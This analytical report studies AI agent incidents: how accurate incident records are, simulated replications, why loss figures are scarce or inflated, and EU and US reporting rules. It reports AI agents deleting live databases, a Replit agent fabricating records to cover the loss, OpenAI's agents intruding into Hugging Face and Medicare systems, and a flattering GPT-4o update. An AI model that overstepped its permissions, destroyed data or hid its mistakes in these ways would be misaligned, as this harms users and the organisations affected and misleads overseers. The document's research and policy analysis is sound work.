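*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) checked the accuracy of records of 253 AI agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. AI agents compared each record with the most detailed source available, such as a company's own account. They confirmed 168 records, corrected 76, usually over a number, a date or a model's name, and couldn't confirm seven. The other two conflicted with their sources. One of them said an AI agent had wiped the finished edit of a television series, but according to the paper, the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error.

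About 30% of the records needed some correction, and the other databases draw on the same kinds of report. The sums in these reports can be unreliable too. In one case an agent sent a large amount of a memecoin (a cryptocurrency that began as a joke) to a stranger who had posted a sad story on X. The researchers cite one headline that put the gift at $250,000 and another that put it at $442,000. The price of such a coin can change a lot within hours, and the recipient might not have been able to sell it all at either value.

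Wang, Alam and colleagues then rebuilt 96 of the incidents as 108 offline simulations. Nearly every simulation has an otherwise identical control without the hazard blamed in the report. For Replit, the hazard was a test suite that used the live database, and in the control the tests used a temporary one. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. In the Replit simulation, models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs.

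In the main runs, the five models did not reproduce the harm in 51 of the 108 simulations. The researchers reproduced it in 39 of those by trying older or weaker models or revising the simulation, and their reported overall success rate of 89% includes these 39. The simulation of a cloud deletion involving Amazon's Kiro never worked, mostly because the public reports left out what led up to the command.

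This is the only evidence here on agents deleting data that has a true denominator, since the team counted every run. But it gives the chance of harm once a hazard is present, and a failure rate also needs the chance of meeting one:

*harm per task = share of tasks that contain a hazard × chance of harm when one is present*

If one task in 10,000 contained a hazard like Replit's shared database, and agents caused harm in a quarter of those tasks, the rate of harm would be one in 40,000. If one task in 100 contained such a hazard, the rate would be one in 400. Nobody has measured how often ordinary work contains these hazards. The simulations don't measure monetary costs either, because all their data is synthetic.

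The study also has a larger share of incidents without attackers than the registry. Of its 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 (86%) had no attacker. In the registry, 34 of the 81 harmful cases in which a generative system acted (42%) were failures without an adversary, and in Cyera's collection 188 of 344 (55%) had no outside attacker. The differences probably come from the rules for inclusion. Wang, Alam and colleagues exclude agents whose owners used them maliciously and put attack campaigns in a separate group, while the registry draws on threat intelligence and includes attacks. Counting records therefore can't show whether accidents or attacks do more harm.

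### Whether mishaps have become more common

Halamish and Tokarev report 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a "sharp step-function increase" from December. They attribute the increase to companies adopting coding agents and other autonomous tools. If their chart covers the 188 cases without an attacker, at most 161 of them fall in the six months from December to May. That would be up to 27 a month, roughly 11 times the earlier average of about 2.5.

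Several things could produce such a jump:

*cases found = tasks × mishaps per task × share made public × share that collectors find*

If agents did three times as much work, people were twice as likely to post about a mishap, and collectors became twice as good at finding the posts, the number of recorded mishaps would rise twelvefold even if agents failed at the same rate per task. Halamish and Tokarev don't report how much agents were used, so we can't separate these factors using their data.

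The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that the share of coverage given to different kinds of AI incident changes over time. After a few widely read stories about deleted databases, users may have become more likely to post their own, and editors more likely to publish them.

How reports are collected probably also affects which mishaps get recorded. Several of Cyera's examples come from the public page where users report problems with Claude Code. GitHub numbers these entries in order, and the highest number in the article is 46,947, so people had opened at least that many by May 2026. Mishaps are much easier to find when a popular tool has a public complaints page than when users complain by private email. Wang, Alam and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and Biswas that reviewed 16,586 such reports for coding tools and found 547 (3%) describing safety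 failures. Again, this percentage doesn't measure the share of tasks that had safety failures.

The rise also appears in a second collection. Among the incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues judged suitable for replication, those without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Better searching in general would have raised both, so something specific to mishaps must have changed. Growing use would explain the difference, since more tasks mean more accidents, while the number of researchers publishing attacks may have grown slowly. A greater willingness to post about accidents would also explain it.

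Mishaps are quite likely increasing, mainly because people use agents more. There is no good evidence that agents make more mistakes per task, and a little evidence that they make fewer. Some reported mistakes reappeared in simulations only with older or weaker models. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs with a hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models on the same simulations. The Sonnet 5.5 test left out 45 of the 108 simulations, 30 of them because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

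## Why cost figures are few and lean toward dramatic cases

Even if agent mishaps are becoming more common, nobody can say what they cost in total. An estimate would need three numbers:

*total loss = tasks run × mishaps per task × mean loss per mishap*

For agents that work with files, accounts and payments, public sources don't supply a usable figure for any of them.

| Term | What public sources give | What is missing |
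|---|---|---|
| Tasks run | Anthropic's analysis of how people use its own agent; estimates of business spending on AI models | A count of tasks across all developers |
| Mishaps per task | Error rates in tests, such as the 12.4% of payment runs in the Agent Money Benchmark that contained a payment or budget error | A rate for ordinary work |
| Mean loss per mishap | A few publicized sums; survey answers about AI incidents in general | The cost of a typical mishap |

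Waymo's cars are the exception, because their mileage and crashes are both public, though what the injuries cost is not.

### Substitutes for the missing numbers

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that for most kinds of AI harm, data on use either doesn't exist or isn't public. Analysts therefore have to combine partial sources.

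*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes a study in which the lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350% a year. Over those two years, incidents roughly quadrupled and use grew about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

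The fall is encouraging, and the company reporting it could gain more from alarm. But it is a trend, and the equation needs a rate. The incident index mixes public incidents with lawsuits, OpenAI's content-moderation figures and counts of accounts that Anthropic banned, and consumer chatbots dominate the usage index. Changes in reporting could also explain much of the fall. In one comparison, entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while business spending on access to AI models rose 25-fold, which cut the ratio of entries to spending to 8.7% of its starting value. The ratio would fall just as far if systems failed as often per dollar as before but the share of failures people reported dropped by 91%. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that underreporting is growing.

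Guessing the number of tasks, the failure rate and the mean loss per failure doesn't help much. Suppose, with invented ranges, that agents run between 1 and 10 billion tasks a year, that between one in a million and one in 10,000 goes wrong, and that the mean loss is between $50 and $5,000. The total would be between $50,000 and $5 billion, a range of five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000). Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range of a quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude.

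### Why victims and developers say little

Some mishaps go unreported because nobody notices them. Trout and colleagues point out that ordinary software often crashes when it fails, but an agent may carry on and produce results that look right. They say the Replit agent that deleted Lemkin's database also made up about 4,000 records, which they describe as a cover-up. An owner who glanced at a full table and checked no further would not have known there was a loss to report. Services Australia learned of the intrusion into its Medicare portal only when OpenAI wrote to it 12 weeks later.

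A victim who notices a loss may not know that an agent caused it, or may not agree that one did. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 of their 487 records, almost a quarter, as debatable about who or what acted. Developers can also struggle to identify a cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. A customer has much less information than a developer. If the engineer's permissions were also too wide, the customer can honestly record the event as human error.

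Cost figures are also scarce because company accounts group spending by what the company bought, such as wages, cloud services or legal advice, and not by what went wrong. The cost of a runaway agent appears as a larger cloud bill, and two days of repairs by salaried staff don't appear at all. The evidence for this cause is indirect. Kumar and colleagues had a field for financial loss but couldn't fill it often enough to use, and fewer than half the executives in WitnessAI's survey said their finance chief models AI risk. Still, this evidence suggests that many firms publish no figure because they don't have one, not because they are keeping it secret.

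Contracts keep other sums out of public view. AI providers often refuse liability for consequential damages (knock-on losses such as missed sales), according to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026). A customer who can't recover a loss has little reason to prove its size in court. When people do sue, many settle privately, as the families suing Character.AI did. Trout and colleagues also cite evidence from cybersecurity that insurers have sometimes helped clients bury damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. Nobody seems to have counted how often confidentiality terms cover agent mishaps, so their importance here is a reasonable guess.

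Companies also worry about their reputations. By August 2025, 72% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 named AI as a material risk in their annual filings, up from 12% in 2023, according to The Conference Board's *AI risks disclosure 2025* (2025). Damage to reputation was the most common concern, mentioned by 38% of companies, according to BetaNews' *Most big US companies now flag AI use*. These filings cover possible harms, not what mishaps have cost, and they show a motive for silence but not that any company acted on it. The conduct of particular companies is better evidence. Someone at Amazon removed the reference to AI from a briefing note about outages, and OpenAI acknowledged its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after outside researchers had published it.

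Finally, most victims have no duty to report. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents. The American laws cover only a few developers and the most serious incidents, and none of the three jurisdictions requires authorities to publish the reports. Firms also have little reason to write up small mishaps, such as one that cost $500, even when they have nothing to hide.

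### Insurers without claims

Insurance records would be a good source for the mean loss, because insurers require evidence before they pay and record the amount. But Xu and colleagues, who study how to price insurance for agents, state that there are no histories yet of closed claims for agents, meaning claims whose final cost is known because the insurer has finished handling them.

Without insurance claims to use, the paper bases its dollar figures on a simulated portfolio of 25,000 agent tasks, 1,000 real logs of agents doing coding work, and 31 public cases that set the scale of the losses. Its main result is that a premium based on the customer and on what the agent did in each task misses the expected loss by $569 on average, compared with $17,700 for a flat premium.

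The simulation also supplied the expected losses, so these figures don't measure what agents actually cost. Software drew a chance of failure for each task and multiplied it by an assumed loss, so the result shows only which pricing method performs better in the simulation. In one example, an agent repairs some date-handling code and then alters a live database. The paper gives the task a 22.1% chance of failure and a stake of $29,200, which makes an expected loss of $6,453 and a premium of $12,324. If the stake were $292,000, the expected loss would be ten times as large, even though the agent's actions were the same.

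Xu and colleagues' reviewers accepted 295 of 300 labels on the real logs without changes, but the paper acknowledges that this supports the labels and not the size of the losses. The 31 public cases are also not a random sample. If publicized losses are larger than typical ones, the simulated losses may be too large.

One reason for the lack of claims is that insurers mostly cover agents unintentionally. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses the term "silent AI" for losses that fall under policies written without AI in mind. If a cyber policy pays for a deleted database, the insurer may record a data loss without mentioning an agent. Trout and colleagues, citing the insurance broker Aon, estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in such policies as of March 2026.

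Insurers had the same trouble with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware outbreak of 2017, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, required its insurers to state in property policies, by 2020, whether they covered cyber losses. Many insurers are now excluding AI losses in a similar way. This makes policies clearer, but it won't produce cost data, because few people file a claim for a loss their policy excludes.

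Even when claims accumulate, outsiders may not see them. Trout and colleagues explain that American insurers can legally pool their claims data but tend to keep it private because it helps them set better prices than their rivals. Major cyber insurers set up a shared data body only in 2021. Agents also change so quickly that many of those involved in claims will be out of date by the time insurers have closed enough claims to calculate an average.

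### The reporting filter in numbers

Mishaps can go unreported for several reasons, and the effects multiply. Suppose victims notice half of all mishaps, trace half of those to the agent, and tell outsiders about a tenth of those, and reporters or database editors publish a fifth of the ones they hear about. One mishap in 200 then becomes public. A $1 million loss would probably be more likely than a $500 one to get through nearly every stage, because people investigate its cause and more of them know about it.

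The next table follows 1,000 mishaps through such a filter. All its inputs are invented.

| Loss per mishap | Number | True total | Chance of publicity | Expected public cases | Loss in public cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 900 | $450,000 | 0.1% | 0.9 | $450 |
| $20,000 | 90 | $1.8 million | 5% | 4.5 | $90,000 |
| $1 million | 10 | $10 million | 60% | 6 | $6 million |
| All | 1,000 | $12.25 million | | 11.4 | $6.09 million |

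About 11 of the 1,000 mishaps become public. Their mean loss is about $534,000, while the true mean is $12,250 and the typical mishap costs $500. Multiplying the public mean by 1,000 gives $534 million, 44 times the true total, while adding up only the public cases gives about half of it.

If the chances of publicity were known, researchers could correct the bias by counting each public case as one divided by its chance, so a publicized $500 mishap would count as 1,000 such mishaps. This correction would be unreliable for small mishaps, because there is about a 41% chance that none of the 900 becomes public, and a researcher would then have no sign that they exist.

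Something similar happened with chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two such conversations for 2024. For 2025 they found 12 entries covering between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Nine of the entries were individual cases or safety tests, so almost the whole count came from the three that summarized many conversations. One of those three drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A developer's own count can include thousands of events that news outlets never reported individually.

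Changing one invented chance at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change | Public cases | Mean loss in public cases | Share of the true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | $534,000 | 50% |
| 2% of $500 mishaps become public | 28.5 | $214,000 | 50% |
| 5% of $1 million mishaps become public | 5.9 | $100,000 | 5% |
| 0.1% of $1 million mishaps become public | 5.4 | $18,600 | 1% |

A public page for complaints, like the one for Claude Code, could easily have the effect shown in the second row, where the public mean falls by 60%. That might look like progress on safety even though the mishaps are the same. In the last row, the public mean is fairly close to the true mean only by luck, and the public cases contain less than 1% of the loss. A modest public average is therefore not evidence that large losses are rare.

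The size of a loss is also only part of what makes a mishap newsworthy. Mengesha and colleagues write that databases built from news reports overrepresent acute, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow, diffuse harm. PocketOS became famous for a nine-second deletion and a written confession, neither of which is much evidence of the cost. An agent that gets one invoice in 50 slightly wrong for a year might cost more without making the news.

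### Pressures that inflate the figures

Some losses go unreported, while other pressures make the reported ones look larger or more numerous. Companies that sell protection have the clearest motive to make losses look large. WitnessAI (2026) announced its survey with the headline that 43% of respondents had $2 million or more in costs from AI-related "security incidents", but the survey question also covered operational incidents. The company advertises the full report, WitnessAI's *2026 Enterprise AI Risk Survey* (2026), as explaining why AI incidents are "becoming million-dollar business events".

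Victims can also gain from publicity. Crane's post probably helped PocketOS get its data back, and GetOnStack had a related product to sell when it described its $47,000 loop. Neither motive makes an account false, but victims who need help tend to post early, when the loss looks worst, as Crane did.

Lawsuits have a similar effect, because a plaintiff has to claim a sum long before a court tests it. Trout and colleagues mention Wolf River Electric, a solar company that sued Google over false statements generated by Google's AI search feature and valued its lost contracts at tens of millions of dollars. Figures like this end up in lists of what AI errors cost, although this case wasn't an agent mishap because the feature only produced text.

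Retelling can also cause one event to be counted several times, as probably happened to the $47,000 loop in Cyera's collection. In the invented example, counting every publicized $1 million mishap twice would bring the public total to $12.09 million, close to the true $12.25 million. The two large errors would nearly cancel out, and nobody could detect them from the total.

### Whether the largest losses are the best hidden

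There is a good case that large losses are the least likely to become public, contrary to what the example assumed. A large company has lawyers to negotiate confidentiality terms and enough money to absorb a $1 million loss quietly, while a developer who loses $6,000 overnight may have little recourse except to blog about it. The public record fits this fairly well. Most of the sums that victims published came from individuals and small firms, and the counts of Amazon's lost orders became public only because Business Insider obtained internal documents.

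Similarly, in WitnessAI's survey, 21% of respondents, about 63 if the percentage covers all 300, put their worst AI incident of the past year at $1 million or more. If one in ten of those incidents was an agent mishap, this small sample of firms would have had about six. Leaving vehicles aside, the public record contains no agent mishap with an independently audited loss of that size. OpenAI's search of its logs after the Hugging Face intrusion comes closest, but estimates of the search's cost rely on OpenAI's own figures. Either the executives' answers are too high, or firms do not disclose most of their large losses, or both.

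On the other hand, companies cannot easily hide a loss that customers can see. When Amazon's checkout failed in March 2026, thousands of shoppers reported it the same day. More employees also know about a large failure, and some of them talk to journalists. Publicity probably depends less on the size of a loss than on whether people outside the firm can see it. A long outage becomes public whatever the company wants, while a corrupted ledger or a mistaken payment to a supplier may stay inside the firm. If five of the ten $1 million mishaps in the example were outages with a 60% chance of publicity, and the other five were internal errors with a 5% chance, the public cases would account for about 27% of the true total.

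Finding out how often large losses become public would take a list of them compiled without regard to publicity. An insurer could check how many of its largest agent claims appeared in the press. A survey could ask randomly chosen firms what their worst mishap cost and whether anyone outside the firm had heard about it. Neither study would need to be very big. Among 50 losses of $1 million or more, about 30 would have appeared in the news if the chance of publicity were 60%, and two or three if it were 5%.

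OpenAI already has a related list, of the more than 100 organizations it notified about its agents' activity. Comparing that list with press coverage would show how often intrusions stay private. It probably wouldn't show how often expensive intrusions do, because many of those organizations may have lost very little.

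## What reporting rules require and what they would need to add

A law requiring companies to report mishaps could overcome some of the reasons for silence, but the EU, Californian and New York laws cover only the most serious events. They place the duty to report on AI companies, although the victim usually knows more about the cost, and none requires a figure for the loss.

### Who must report, and what sets off the duty

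The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. The one in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the official online text of that article, falls on providers of high-risk systems, meaning companies that supply AI for uses such as hiring or credit scoring. They must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

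- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This duty has little practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. The European Commission also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline that Article 73 set for its guidance. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced only a draft on 26 September.

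Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), companies should generally consider the monetary value of a harm when judging whether it is serious, and property damage has to exceed 5% of the purchase price to count. But the Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a field for the number of users affected and none for a sum of money or hours lost. A company could therefore work out the cost of an incident to decide whether to file a report, then leave that figure off the form.

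The Act's other duty, in *Article 55*, has applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

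The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI can sign to help show that they comply, defines "undue delay" in days. It also lists nine things to report, including the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the root cause, but not cost. The Commission's form for these models follows the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

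California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by the amount of computing used in training. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers:

- harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
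- theft of a model, or loss of control over one, that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe

Under California's law, a report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Financial losses therefore matter only if they reach the billion-dollar threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

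| Rule | Who reports | What sets it off | Deadline | Must the report state a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (postponed in practice) | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | No |
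| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Largely as in California | 72 hours | No |

### Three events tested against the rules

The test below assumes that every rule is already in force and that every event happened in the rule's territory. Otherwise most answers would depend only on when and where the event happened. PocketOS, for example, is an American firm, so another country's rules might not apply to it.

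| | PocketOS deletion | Kiro outage | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No, a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system | No, for the same reason | No, the agents were models under test |
| Article 55 and the Code | Probably not, because the data came back | No, the service came back | Yes under the Code; less clear under the Act alone |
| California and New York | No, nobody was hurt and the loss was far below $1 billion | No, for the same reasons | Only if the agents' conduct counts as deceiving OpenAI |

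The PocketOS incident would not have to be reported even if the Act classed coding agents as high-risk. Under the draft guidance, property damage is serious when the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose. Whether the property can be restored also counts, and Railway restored the data within about two days. The 5% test is hard to apply because a firm's own booking records have no purchase price. The guidance treats the loss of essential records as irreversible when nobody can reliably restore them, but only for critical infrastructure, which does not include a car rental firm's bookings.

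A report would have been easier to justify on the Saturday, when Crane believed that three months of data was permanently lost. By the 15-day deadline, the case for filing would have been weak. A rule based only on the final state of the data leaves out the emergency work customers did that Saturday, which was probably most of the cost.

The Kiro outage would not qualify for reporting either, for similar reasons. Cost Explorer came back after 13 hours, and losing a spending report in one region is not a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Even if it were, the draft guidance would exclude incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, and Amazon says the outage was user error. So in a similar dispute over a high-risk system, whether the authorities received a report could depend on the company's own view of the cause.

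Of the three, current rules clearly cover only the Hugging Face intrusion. The Code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July 2026, so its report was due by 25 July. It told the Commission in time, at least informally. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, citing Reuters, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic told Commission officials about their incidents before making them public.

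Commentators disagree about whether the law required a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, thought that the Act may not have required OpenAI's report, though Hennis writes for a firm that sells compliance training. The texts allow both readings. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks, which the Code adds, so under the Act alone an intrusion counts only if it seriously harms property or breaches a law such as the EU's data protection rules. The Act also excludes models used only for research before release, which may include one of the two models involved.

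Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI, by contrast, filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed this, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. A count of formal reports would therefore partly reflect how cautious each company's lawyers are.

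A complete and accurate report on the Hugging Face intrusion might still omit its cost. OpenAI could truthfully describe the harm as 41 compromised servers. Hugging Face is the one that knows how long its engineers took to rebuild them, and these rules don't require it to file a report. The Code's reports go to regulators, and its reporting measures don't require a developer to tell the victim. Services Australia wasn't notified during the 12 weeks before OpenAI wrote to it about the Medicare portal.

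### Two proposals for better reports

The OECD's common reporting framework comes closest to recording costs, because it has an optional field for quantities such as economic losses and people affected. The Commission's draft guidance is meant to align with the OECD's work wherever possible, but its draft reporting form left out almost everything in this field except the number of people affected. Making the field mandatory, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, would be a small change.

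The framework by Ezell and colleagues is designed for finding out why an agent failed. It covers three kinds of information and separates what every report should include from what a company should keep in case investigators request it.

| Information | In every report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts that bear on the incident | Full inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and anonymized user identifiers |
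| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, links to public documents, settings such as the random seed | Training methods, a log of changes between versions, and a secure way to rerun the system |
| Tools | What each tool is, what it lets the agent do, and what login it needs | What the agent tried to do with it, how it got access, and the tool's state before and after |

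This information would answer the main open questions about two of the test cases. Cursor's system logs would show whether its guardrail was switched on when the agent deleted PocketOS's volume, and Kiro's would show whether an engineer approved the deletion in that case. Neither set of logs would show what the failure cost or how long repairs took, so the framework needs a companion record for that.

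Ezell and colleagues argue that public data can't replace these records, because news reports and voluntary submissions seldom include logs. Public notices about the Copilot flaw, for example, described what an attacker could do but omitted the details needed to explain why the assistant complied. Developers have the logs but keep their analyses private and have little incentive to share them. A regulator could compel disclosure and combine reports from several companies.

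In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues could not determine how much access an agent's tools had for any of the 487 records. For 390 records, the sources didn't mention how any safeguards had performed. Excessive permissions contributed to many of the publicized losses, so the missing access information makes losses harder to attribute.

Better reporting also depends on companies keeping their logs long enough. When Ezell and colleagues checked in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both it and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they kept nothing. An owner who discovers a corrupted ledger two months later may find that the logs have been deleted. Under the Code, signatories keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but this doesn't help if a company deleted the logs before anyone noticed a problem.

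### What aviation and breach reporting can measure

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report unsafe situations, including ones that caused no harm. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally won't punish someone for an unintentional violation if they filed a report within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The FAA therefore learns of mistakes that people would otherwise hide.

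These reports are good evidence about how errors happen and which ones recur, but Kumar and colleagues note that the system's own managers say the reports can't be used to estimate the total frequency of events or a stable trend. A pilot who thinks a controller saw the mistake has more reason to file than one who thinks nobody noticed, and the share who file can change from year to year. The system also isn't designed to record costs.

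Statisticians calculate aviation accident rates by dividing the number of accidents, which operators must report, by flight hours. For private flying, the FAA estimates those hours by surveying a sample of aircraft owners. AI agents have no comparable accident count or measure of use.

VERIS, a format for describing security incidents developed by the telecoms company Verizon, deals with cost more directly. It has standard codes for who acted, what they did, what they affected and how, plus fields for kinds of loss such as business disruption, response and recovery, and legal costs. Volunteers maintain a database of publicly disclosed breaches in this format. Kumar and colleagues note the volunteers' warning that legal requirements skew its contents, since American hospitals have to disclose large breaches of patient records while a factory that loses its designs may never need to tell anyone.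 The format makes breaches comparable, but the database can include only the losses that victims disclose, and it has no denominator for calculating how often breaches happen.

### A minimal record

A useful record for agent mishaps could take its cost fields from VERIS and its causes from Ezell and colleagues, and it could protect people who report, as aviation does. It should be short enough for a small firm to complete in half an hour. The table shows such a record, filled in for PocketOS.

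| Field | What the filer enters | PocketOS | Who could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Date, agent, model, tools, any outside attacker | 24 April 2026; Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6; a direct request to Railway; no attacker | No gap |
| Outcome | Realized harm or near miss | Realized harm | No gap |
| Direct loss | Band | Don't know; the data came back, but nobody has valued the interrupted service | Crane |
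| Recovery cost | Band and staff hours | Band unknown; at least one full day of Crane's time | Crane and Railway |
| Downstream loss | Band, number of parties, their hours | All customers, according to Crane; their number, hours and losses unknown | The rental firms |
| Recovered money | Band | Don't know | Crane |
| Recoverability | All, part or none; how long; from which copy | All, after about two days, from a Railway copy that Crane didn't know about; his own copy was three months old | No gap |
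| Attribution factors | Each factor without which the loss would have been smaller | The agent's decision to delete; a token with full access; no delay on direct requests; backups deleted with the data; an old independent copy | Cursor, on its guardrail |
| Near misses | Number in the past year with the same agent | Don't know | Crane and Cursor |
| Denominator | Tasks the agent ran for this owner in the past year | Don't know | Cursor |
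| Basis | Invoice, log, estimate or guess; date of last revision | Two published accounts that mostly agree; no invoices | Crane |

All four money fields are unknown, but Crane could probably fill in most of them from his calendar and his bank statements.

Loss bands are better than exact sums because people will answer more readily if they don't have to give a falsely precise figure. The bands could be zero, under $1,000, and then tenfold steps up to $1 million. Above that the filer should give a figure, because an open top band would hide the size of the largest losses, which matter most to the total. An analyst could count each loss between $10,000 and $100,000 as about $31,600, which is off by a factor of 3.2 at most. If filers chose the right bands, a total of many such entries would be off by no more than that.

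The attribution field lists factors without percentages because the savings from several fixes can add up to more than the loss, as the backup example near the start showed. Across many reports, these lists still show which fix would have prevented the most losses.

The record should also have a permanent identifier and a field for the number of victims. The Agent Incident Registry counts a campaign as one record however many people it affected, which is reasonable for studying causes but would distort a sum of losses. Filers should be able to revise an entry. The Code already works this way for serious incidents, with an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution, and signatories can state that they don't yet have some information. If PocketOS had filed on a similar schedule, its first report would have listed three months of lost data and its final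 report none.

Near misses and the total number of agent tasks (the denominator) are the hardest fields for a victim to complete. The Code covers near misses only when they form part of a pattern connected with a serious incident, so a developer whose agents nearly deleted a thousand databases without deleting any would not have to report them. Developers could report both numbers, perhaps every quarter, with tasks divided into a few types such as editing files, running cloud commands and making payments. Victims would report losses, and somebody would need to match their reports with the developers' figures.

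Suppose a random sample of 1,000 firms ran 40 million agent tasks in a year and reported 80 mishaps that cost $400,000 in total. The rate would be two mishaps per million tasks, the mean loss $5,000, and the expected cost one cent per task.

### Objections and possible replies

Firms will object that filling in forms takes time. If the record took half an hour of work at $100 an hour, it would cost $50, which is a tenth of a $500 mishap and 0.005% of a $1 million one, so requiring it for every small loss would be wasteful. The Commission's draft guidance also excludes minor incidents, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action.

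Requiring reports only for losses above a threshold, plus details on a sample of smaller mishaps, would remove most of the reporting burden. In the previous section's invented example of 1,000 mishaps, a duty to report losses above $10,000 would produce 100 reports covering $11.8 million of the $12.25 million total, or 96%. Asking for details of one in 20 of the smaller mishaps would add 45 reports and give a fair estimate of the rest. A sample alone wouldn't be enough because it could miss rare, large losses. If one firm in 10,000 lost $1 million in a year, a random sample of 2,000 firms would have about an 82% chance of including none of those firms.

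Legal exposure is a more serious objection, since reporting that an agent caused a loss could help someone sue. Ezell and colleagues list uncertainty about liability among the reasons companies hesitate to document incidents. The Commission has partly addressed this by including in its draft form a declaration that filing is not a conclusion that the system caused the harm. According to act legal, it takes the same position on reports about general-purpose models. This limits what a report means, but it may not stop a claimant from obtaining the report in court. A law could go further and bar the use of the form as evidence, while leaving logs, invoices and witnesses available to the court. That would protect the person who reports without making it harder for victims to prove their losses.

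Companies could also exploit reporting rules to look safer than they are. Under the EU and Californian rules, the reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has fewer to report. A firm could split one $30,000 loss into three of $9,900 and one of $300 to stay below a $10,000 reporting threshold. If an average task took ten tool calls, a developer could cut its reported mishap rate by 90% by counting each call as a task. Fixed definitions would deal with the last two problems, for instance by requiring firms to add together all losses from a single cause. Deliberate ignorance is harder to prevent. An auditor could check a random sample of logs for destructive actions and compare them with the company's reports, but only if the company kept the logs.

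Reporting rules also need to keep honest companies from looking worse than careless ones. Kumar and colleagues warn that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in their registry, and carmakers' crash reports have the same problem. Publishing rates alongside the results of the log checks would help, and raw counts should not be used to rank companies.

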